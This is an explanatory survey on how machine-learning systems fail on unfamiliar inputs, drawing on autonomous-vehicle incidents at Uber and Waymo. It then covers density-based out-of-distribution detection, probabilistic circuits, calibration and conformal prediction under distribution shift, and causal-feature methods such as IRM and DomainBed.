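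Uber fixed the problem mainly by changing the software's rules. The new software kept an object's history when its category changed, accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed this problem, but weak evidence about problems it had not yet found.

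### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's customers, about 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune (2025). The city's main robotaxi operator was Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also requested confirmation from remote staff, and the outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected cellular networks.

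The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so the SFCTA figure may count stalls rather than cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

One dark traffic signal was a known unknown, and Waymo had a rule and a human check for it. The company was much less prepared for the combined effect of thousands of them. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every two hours, at unrelated times. About eight staff can keep up on average. If a power cut makes every car need a minute of help every ten minutes, the service needs 100 staff. Waymo said its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company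 declined to disclose how many remote staff it had per car.

The jam was also hard to clear because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may need to free particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a rule that, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, lets emergency officials require a company to direct its cars out of an area, or keep them away from it, within two minutes.

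### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. As in Tempe, the sensors had registered something important and the system responded badly to it.

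Waymo's cars had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when they drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company did not explain whether engineers had written those priorities or training had produced them. It stopped freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

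*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but within days three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for entering closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

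Waymo's cars may well make roads safer by reducing crashes caused by human error, as a company spokesperson told reporters, but a low average crash rate gives little information about how the cars behave in rare conditions.

### Operating limits, safety rules and end-to-end driving

Restricting a system's operational design domain is quick. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather data and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. More than two weeks later, it was still developing a permanent remedy. The freeway ban likewise removes the danger of closed freeway lanes, even if no one has found out why the software enters them.

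Such limits can exclude only conditions that someone has listed and the company can check. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped city and rural roads at up to 45 mph, except in heavy rain or snow, and Herzberg's crossing fell within it. According to a Waymo map, California had approved a larger operating area for the company a month before the power failure, but a geographic limit cannot exclude a power failure inside the approved area.

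Explicit safety rules can help inside the domain. Volvo's braking system is the best example from Tempe, because it only had to detect that something was on a collision course. Such rules are also precise enough for engineers to attempt proofs about them. The work-zone failures show how hard it is to write and apply a rule for something as varied as a "closed lane", which signs, cones or a police officer's hand signals may indicate.

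End-to-end driving removes most of these intermediate rules. A single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking, and it learns to do this mainly from recordings of human driving. It needs no table of goals that could omit jaywalking. But human drivers rarely come close to crashing, so the recordings contain few examples of the situations that matter most, and developers add simulated ones.

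Studies of learned planning support this use of simulation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a driving policy on over 100,000 miles of city driving. Adding reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and receives rewards for driving safely, cut failures in the hardest test scenarios by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) used no human driving data. Its policy trained against copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, beat earlier systems on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

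In both studies, the policy received the positions of other road users from a simulator or an existing perception system. The results therefore do not cover driving from raw sensor data, and errors like the changing labels in Tempe could still mislead the policy. Simulation also has its own unknown unknowns, because a policy can practise with jaywalkers or a citywide power cut only if the simulator produces them.

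Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. After the San Francisco outage, Elon Musk posted that his company Tesla's robotaxis, which use end-to-end driving, had been unaffected, as Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. But Musk competes with Waymo, and Tesla's cars in the city had human drivers at the wheel who could take over at a dark intersection, whereas Waymo's had no driver on board.

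## Density models and confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Uber's software had a category for objects it could not identify, but a system also needs a way to tell when an input belongs in that category. One long-standing proposal is to fit a density model p(x), which measures how densely the training data lie around each possible input x, and program the system to decline to answer wherever p(x) is very low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

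### Class confidence and input density

Suppose two classes are equally common and a measurement x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each, centred at 0 for the first class and at 2 for the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the second class are the ratio of the two densities:

odds = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

At x = 10 the odds are e¹⁸, or about 66 million to 1, so the model gives the second class a probability of over 99.999%. Yet the density of the second class at that point is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the overall density of the two classes is half that. Fewer than one in 10¹⁵ measurements from the second class would be 10 or more.

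The calculation is correct, but the class probability, like those of the insect classifier, assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes. The density measures how common such inputs are. At x = 1 the class probabilities are 50% each, the lowest confidence possible, but the overall density is at its highest, about 0.24. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would therefore reject the most typical measurement and accept the strange one.

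In this example, checking the density would solve the problem, because the density is known exactly and there is only one variable. A photograph has thousands of variables, and engineers have to learn the density of photographs from examples.

### House numbers that score higher than the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a neural density model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood, or density under the model, of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset. They reported it in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image.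 A rule that rejected low-density images would have discarded the CIFAR-10 photographs first, even though the model was trained on similar ones.

Two other kinds of density model gave the same result. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Glow converts each image reversibly into a point in a simple distribution. The image's density is the density of that point multiplied by a factor for how much the conversion stretches the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had the higher likelihood even in a version of Glow with the same factor for every image. Their higher likelihood therefore doesn't require a difference in this factor, although the factor was much higher for house numbers in the original Glow.

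They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two datasets have similar average pixel values but the house numbers vary less around them. Lower variance can raise likelihood even with one variable. Under a normal model with mean 0 and variance 1, the average log-density of a dataset with mean 0 is a constant minus half the dataset's variance. The amount subtracted is 0.5 for data from the training distribution but only 0.125 for data with a variance of a quarter, so the unfamiliar data score higher. These small differences add up over thousands of pixels. As this explanation predicts, moving an image's colours towards grey raised its likelihood. Averaging five models did not help. The derivation is approximate and covers only the version of Glow with a constant stretching factor, so it may not fully explain the results for other models.

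Density can also be misleading in high dimensions. If 3,072 values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero. But the squares of the values in a typical draw add up to about 3,072, give or take 80, so in practice no draw lands near that point. Typicality tests therefore also flag inputs with unusually high likelihood.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list several other repairs. One compares the likelihood with that from a second model, which captures only general background statistics. Another corrects for how simple the image is. A third, likelihood regret, measures how much the likelihood would rise if part of the model were refitted to the image. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) presents an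 entropy-based method for models like Glow. The problem may be mostly confined to images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it seldom occurs in tables of data.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a density model whose structure makes exact calculation efficient. Its bottom nodes, called leaves, are simple distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply their inputs, treating them as independent. Sum nodes take a weighted average of their inputs, treating the data as a mixture of groups.

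For example, a small circuit might describe patients by fever and cough. Its sum node mixes two groups. In the first, which contains 30% of patients, 90% have a fever and 80% have a cough. In the second, which contains the other 70%, the figures are 10% and 20%. The probability that a patient has both symptoms is

P(fever, cough) = 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.8) + 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.216 + 0.014 = 0.23

If nobody recorded whether the patient coughs, the circuit replaces both cough values with 1, and P(fever) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The probability of a cough given a fever is 0.23/0.34, or about 68%, compared with 38% among all patients.

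This shortcut requires the circuit to be smooth, meaning that all inputs to a sum node cover the same variables, and decomposable, meaning that the inputs to a product node share no variables. These conditions let the circuit sum over a missing variable at its leaves, where the probabilities add up to 1. This takes one pass through the circuit, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of connections. Without this structure, summing over 100 unrecorded yes-or-no symptoms could require 2¹⁰⁰ terms. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, engineers can now train circuits with millions of parameters on graphics processors.

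Exact inference computes answers from the circuit's distribution without approximation, but that distribution may be wrong. Researchers had often assumed that circuits were well calibrated and robust to unfamiliar data. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (Ventola, Braun et al., 2023) tested this assumption by training a circuit to classify house numbers and rejecting inputs whose class probabilities were too evenly spread. With the threshold set to accept 95% of house numbers, the circuit rejected only 24% of images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

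The measurement of 10 in the two-class example shows how this can happen. The circuit computes class probabilities from a ratio of densities, which can be extreme even when both densities are tiny. ICLR Blogposts gives another reason for poor calibration. Training usually fits the joint distribution of inputs and classes, which does not guarantee calibrated class probabilities.

### Tractable dropout inference

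Ventola and colleagues proposed a remedy based on dropout, a technique from neural networks. A program randomly removes some of a network's connections, runs it many times and measures how much the output varies. In a circuit, one pass can calculate this variation directly. Suppose each connection into a sum node survives with probability q, and input i has weight wᵢ, mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ. If the inputs are independent, the node's output has

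mean = q × Σ wᵢmᵢ

variance = q × Σ wᵢ²[vᵢ + (1 − q)mᵢ²]

With q = 0.8, the result for fever and cough has a mean of 0.184 and a standard deviation of about 0.087, which is 47% of the mean. For fever without cough, the standard deviation is only 35% of the mean, although this combination is rarer. The two groups contribute almost equally to that result, so losing one connection matters less. Dropout therefore measures how much an answer depends on a few connections, not how unusual the input is.

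Averaged over all thresholds, the method detected 82% of LSUN images, up from 30%, and 65% of images from CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, up from 29%. These averages don't account for wrongly rejected house numbers, but the balance between the two errors also improved. At a middling threshold, the circuit rejected 13% of house numbers and missed 10% of LSUN images. Without dropout, the best balance was 29% of house numbers rejected and 22% of LSUN images missed.

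On the same measure, an ordinary neural network detected 81% of the images in each set with dropout and 56% without it. The circuit was worse than this purely data-driven network before the remedy and no better overall after it. The circuit was faster, however, because the neural network needed 100 passes per image.

The improvement does not carry over to every task. Bhumika K and colleagues tested circuits on batches of records from five tables, treating one class as familiar and the others as new. With batches of 1,000 records, dropout inference detected 78.5% of the unfamiliar batches and plain likelihood 77.4%. Their method, which compares likelihoods at many nodes inside the circuit with the averages the circuit predicts, detected 98.7% of unfamiliar batches of only 100 records.

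In *Membership Circuits*, Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues calculate exact p-values for whether an input belongs to the training distribution. They report that their test can also reveal when a circuit has failed to capture its dataset. The test checks whether data match the circuit, so the circuit's own errors can look like novelty. On full-resolution images of handwritten digits, it flagged 82% of batches of 1,000 familiar images as unfamiliar. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) instead makes a trained circuit less sensitive to noise and shift, without needing the original data.

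### How calibration gets worse under shift

Many classifiers have no density model, so users can rely only on the classifier's confidence. Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits of 10, 4 and 4 in the earlier example become 5, 2 and 2, and the probability of the first category falls from 99.5% to 91%, though the prediction stays the same. But T may be wrong for shifted data because it was chosen on familiar data.

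*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. It found that traditional corrections applied after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites this work as showing that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift.

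Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed the same protocol with newer methods. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary and heavily corrupted images. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Calibration error, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Calibration error, corrupted images |
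|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4 points | 55.8% | 32.3 points |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 2.1 points | 57.8% | 25.1 points |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7 points | 57.5% | 20.6 points |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2 points | 54.7% | 30.8 points |

The single network was right on only 56% of the corrupted images. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on those images was about 88%. The deep ensemble was better calibrated, but its calibration error of 20.6 points is still large.

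### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. These predictions often disagree on shifted data, as those of the 50 copies in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment did on pixelated images. When they disagree, averaging lowers the confidence. If two networks give "cat" 99% and a third gives "dog" 99%, the average for "cat" is about 66%. BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing most of the weights among its members. Zamyatin and colleagues found that this sharing made the members nearly identical, which explains why BatchEnsemble performed like a single network.

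Researchers often regard ensembles as an approximation to a Bayesian neural network. A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over its weights, updates it with the training data, and averages predictions over the updated distribution, called the posterior. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) explains that computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible for modern networks. Ensembles are simpler, but each added network requires more memory and computation. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says ensembles are widely regarded as the best practical method for estimating uncertainty in deep learning.

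A better approximation to the posterior does not necessarily make predictions more robust. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) says it is unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging reliably helps under shift. How much ensembles help also depends on the data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles assign about 20% more likelihood than a single model to the test data in standard image benchmarks, but less than 1% more in classification tasks on graphs (networks of linked items). The gains were no larger under covariate shift.

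Averaging can reveal uncertainty only where the models disagree. In the two-class example, suppose we fit several models, each estimating the two class centres from a fresh sample of 100 measurements per class. The estimates will differ slightly, but at x = 10 practically every model will give the second class a probability over 99.99%. Neither an ensemble nor a Bayesian average of such models would indicate that a third class might exist.

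### Calibration with broader training data

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks to study calibration under realistic shifts, such as new scanners, new places and different ways of staining tissue. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. After a further test, the researchers attributed the gain to the broader pretraining rather than to model size. Ensembles of the fine-tuned classifiers were the best calibrated overall. This is evidence for data-driven models, because the improvement did not require anyone to specify the task's variables or rules.

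For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better under shift when they added some unrelated images to the calibration data. Photographs of textures helped even with medical scans. This may be because the added images lead the procedure to choose a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs. That would also fit the finding that better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data. In ensembles, the added images often made calibration worse.

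Good calibration in these tests does not guarantee good calibration in other foundation models. *Beyond Accuracy* audited papers on foundation models for satellite and other geographic data and found none that reported calibration with standard measures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. It does not try to make each probability accurate. SPIE-AD, the fault detector discussed earlier, uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms.

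Suppose a hospital has a trained classifier and 99 labelled cases that played no part in its training. For each case, the method computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new patient, it returns every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.7, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the new case is like the others, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

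P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor one will produce larger sets. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage could be 95% for nine-tenths of patients and only 45% for the remaining tenth, which still averages 90%.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as the joint distribution of the cases staying the same when their order changes. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but distribution shift usually breaks it. A system can cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the safety margins of interacting agents changes how they behave, which may invalidate the guarantee behind the new margins.

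Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the coverage of prediction sets in eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifiers learned from records before February 2020. Lee calibrated the sets for 90% coverage on records from February to July and tested them on later records. Coverage fell to between 12% and 22% in three tasks and to between 73% and 87% in four others, but stayed at 99.9% in the last. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but could not identify which would fail badly.

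In at least two of the three worst cases, the most important input was a sales document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the old and the new data. The document number alone does not explain the failures, because coverage fell far less in a similar test on pre-pandemic records. Across 16 tasks, Lee found that coverage tended to fall further when a classifier depended heavily on one input. Such dependence was a useful warning sign for one family of models based on decision trees, but much less so for neural networks.

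### Conformal methods for shifting data

Several versions of conformal prediction replace exchangeability with a weaker assumption. For covariate shift, *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes weighting each calibration case by how common such inputs are now compared with before. If night-time images are three times as common as before, each one counts three times. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also surveys methods for label shift and methods that prepare for the worst shift within a chosen range.

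In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on the classifier's own guesses for new, unlabeled inputs. They derive a lower bound on coverage from the classifier's error on the old data and the size of the shift. Their method recovered some of the lost coverage but returned larger prediction sets.

Adaptive conformal inference works without a model of the shift, but it needs the correct answer after each prediction. It enlarges the next prediction sets after a miss and shrinks them slightly after a success. For a 90% coverage target, the adjustment after a miss is nine times as large, so the two balance when one prediction in ten misses. In Lee's three worst tasks, this raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points. But in predicting which sales group would handle an order, the sets grew to contain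 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups, too many to be useful.

If its weights were correct, the weighted method would sensibly return both classes for the measurement of 10 in the two-class example, because the new input's weight would far exceed those of all the calibration cases. But calculating the weights requires the ratio of the new density to the old one, which is hard to estimate for photographs. And if the measurement came from a third class, even a set containing both known classes would be wrong.

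## Causal features tested in new domains

In two of the worst failures in Lee's supply-chain tests, the classifier's most important input was a sales document number, which can help predict how a company handles an order without influencing how it is handled. In large tests, models have not predicted more accurately in new settings when they relied on the causes of an outcome, though many researchers want models to do so because they expect causes to work the same way everywhere. Still, a 2024 theorem shows that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model.

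### Spurious correlations and stable causes

A correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network can score well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but then fails on a cow on a beach.

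The argument for using causal features assumes that each variable has its own mechanism, which sets its value from its direct causes and some noise, and that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. If a new domain does not alter the mechanism that produces y, then P(y | direct causes of y) stays the same, however much the other mechanisms change.

For example, suppose x₁ causes y and y causes x₂:

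y = x₁ + noise with variance 10

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

A model that uses only the cause predicts y = x₁ and has a mean squared error of 10. The best prediction from both variables is (1/11)x₁ + (10/11)x₂, with an error of 0.91. If a faulty instrument then adds 100 to every x₂, this prediction is off by about 91 and its mean squared error rises above 8,000, while the causal model's error stays at 10.

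Arjovsky and colleagues judge a model by its largest expected loss across the environments that such changes could produce. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar standard. It proves that if an adversary chooses the test conditions, predicting from a set of features whose relation to y stays the same is optimal. Most tests measure average accuracy rather than worst-case loss, and much of the later dispute comes from this difference.

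### Invariant Risk Minimization and the coloured digits

Selecting among the pixels of a photograph cannot identify the causes in it. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn stable features from such data. IRM requires training data from several environments, such as different places or times. Engineers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which discards the information about what varies between them.

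"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests IRM on images of handwritten digits, with one label for the digits 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A rule based on colour alone is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

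IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. The practical version minimises

Σₑ { Rₑ(f) + λ × [dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1]² }

Here f is the network's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and λ is a weight the engineer chooses. The number w rescales the output, which makes the predictions more or less confident. If some rescaling would lower the loss in an environment, the derivative for that environment is not zero, so the penalty is positive.

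In this task, the penalty applies to a colour rule but not to a shape rule. The best confidence for a colour rule is 85% across the two training environments combined. This is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the derivative is about 0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second. For a shape rule, 75% confidence is right in both environments, so the derivative is zero in each. But the colour rule has the lower prediction loss, 0.42 per environment against 0.56, so λ must exceed about 19 before the shape rule has the lower total loss.

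| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM had lower training accuracy, but its test accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a network given no colour information. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, but only for linear models trained on enough sufficiently different environments. They left the nonlinear case open. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies that case in a version of the task with two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour.

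### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers behind IRM, soon tested it more widely. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods that train on several domains and must then work in a new one. They compared nine training methods on seven image collections. Two of the collections are artificial variations on handwritten digits, and the other five have more natural differences, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

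Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains, IRM 66.0% and the best of the other methods 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average with any of them. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections. They suspected this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the training images.

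IRM's success on the coloured digits depended on how the researchers chose its settings. When they chose them using held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used images from the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. (These scores average over hiding each of the three environments in turn, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) A model that relies on colour does well on held-out images from the training domains, so choosing settings with those images favours a small λ. Choosing them with test-domain images requires labelled examples, which nobody has in real use when the domain has yet to appear.

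Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim that this refuted the specialised methods, which might gain from the same improvements. They also noted that in every collection except the coloured digits, a new domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. This is covariate shift, under which a sufficiently good ordinary model stays correct.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that specialised methods still do not consistently beat ordinary training, but that ensembles do, by a large margin, as do networks whose weights are averaged over different points in training. They argue that a few training domains are not enough to check whether a feature is stable, so a method that forces the domains to look alike may discard causal information that a new domain will require. Ensembles tend to keep that information.

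### Hand-picked causes in 16 prediction tasks

In a table of personal data, each column has a meaning, so people can judge which columns are causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those whose influence on the outcome is plausible or might run both ways.

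One task was to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with domains defined by race. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt judged four to be causal: education, sex, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set had 17 features, including obesity and diet. Another six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, meaning diabetes influences them.

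Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the original domains and in the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

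In seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy in the move to a new domain than models using only causal features. The loss was smaller with the strict causes only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model's prediction was the same for everyone. In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain, even though anti-causal features alone sometimes predicted extremely badly there.

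Automated methods did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search data for causal relations seldom found any causes.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a feature could explain the results, by removing and adding single features and trying 500 random subsets of features in each task. The only exceptions came from a task in which the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain rose when they removed the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exceptions do not favour causal features.

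They add that social scientists would not be surprised by this, because causal effects themselves often differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

### Misjudged causes and hidden variables

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tests did not meet the conditions of the causal argument. They re-examined three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while that relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. The supposed causes may have been misclassified, or hidden variables may have affected both them and the outcome. The causal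 argument requires the model to include every direct cause, which is rarely possible.

They also ran a simulation in which the outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. For simplicity, suppose r is a single feature, a and b are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. If s stays at 1, a model that uses both features has a mean squared error of 1, and a model that uses only x has an error of 2. If s changes to −1, the errors are 5 and 2, respectively. The simulation by Machlanski and colleagues showed the same reversal. But r also helps to produce y in this equation, so the simulation shows the value of features whose relationship to y is stable, whether or not they are causes.

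This reply explains the results but doesn't make causal selection more useful in practice. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner, so other modellers would probably make similar mistakes. Modellers would need labelled data from the new domain to check directly whether a feature's relation to the outcome has changed. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and doubt only that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. They suggest other tests where causal methods may do better, such as predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's records system.

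### Mild shifts and worst cases

Even with the right causes and no hidden variables, causal features help only if the shift is large. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer. Two causes, x₁ and x₂, produce the outcome y, which produces two symptoms, x₃ and x₄:

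y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

x₃ = y + noise, x₄ = y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. In a new population, something adds t to each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, while the mechanism behind x₄ stays the same. A model trained on the old population has the following mean squared error in the new one.

| Features used | Error | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
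| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model with all four features is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. The model with only the causes is never the best, because the stable symptom always adds useful information. The causal argument implies only that the causal model's error will not grow with t.

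*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a causally motivated method that was only competitive with other methods in average accuracy across domains, but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. A test that averages over mild shifts would not show this benefit.

The skin cancer model also shows how the search for invariance can miss an unknown unknown. If the training data come from two populations that differ only in x₁, every symptom looks stable, including x₃. Kostin and colleagues point out that IRM and similar methods would then learn the same model as ordinary training, and its error has no upper limit. More data from those two populations would not reveal the problem.

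### A few examples from the new domain

Kostin and colleagues ask how much causal knowledge helps when a few labelled examples from the new population are available. If the causes, or what has shifted, are only partly known, several sets of features might be stable. They train one model for each set on the plentiful old data and discard the models that differ too much from one trained only on the new examples. They then repeatedly combine the remaining models and remove those far from the combination.

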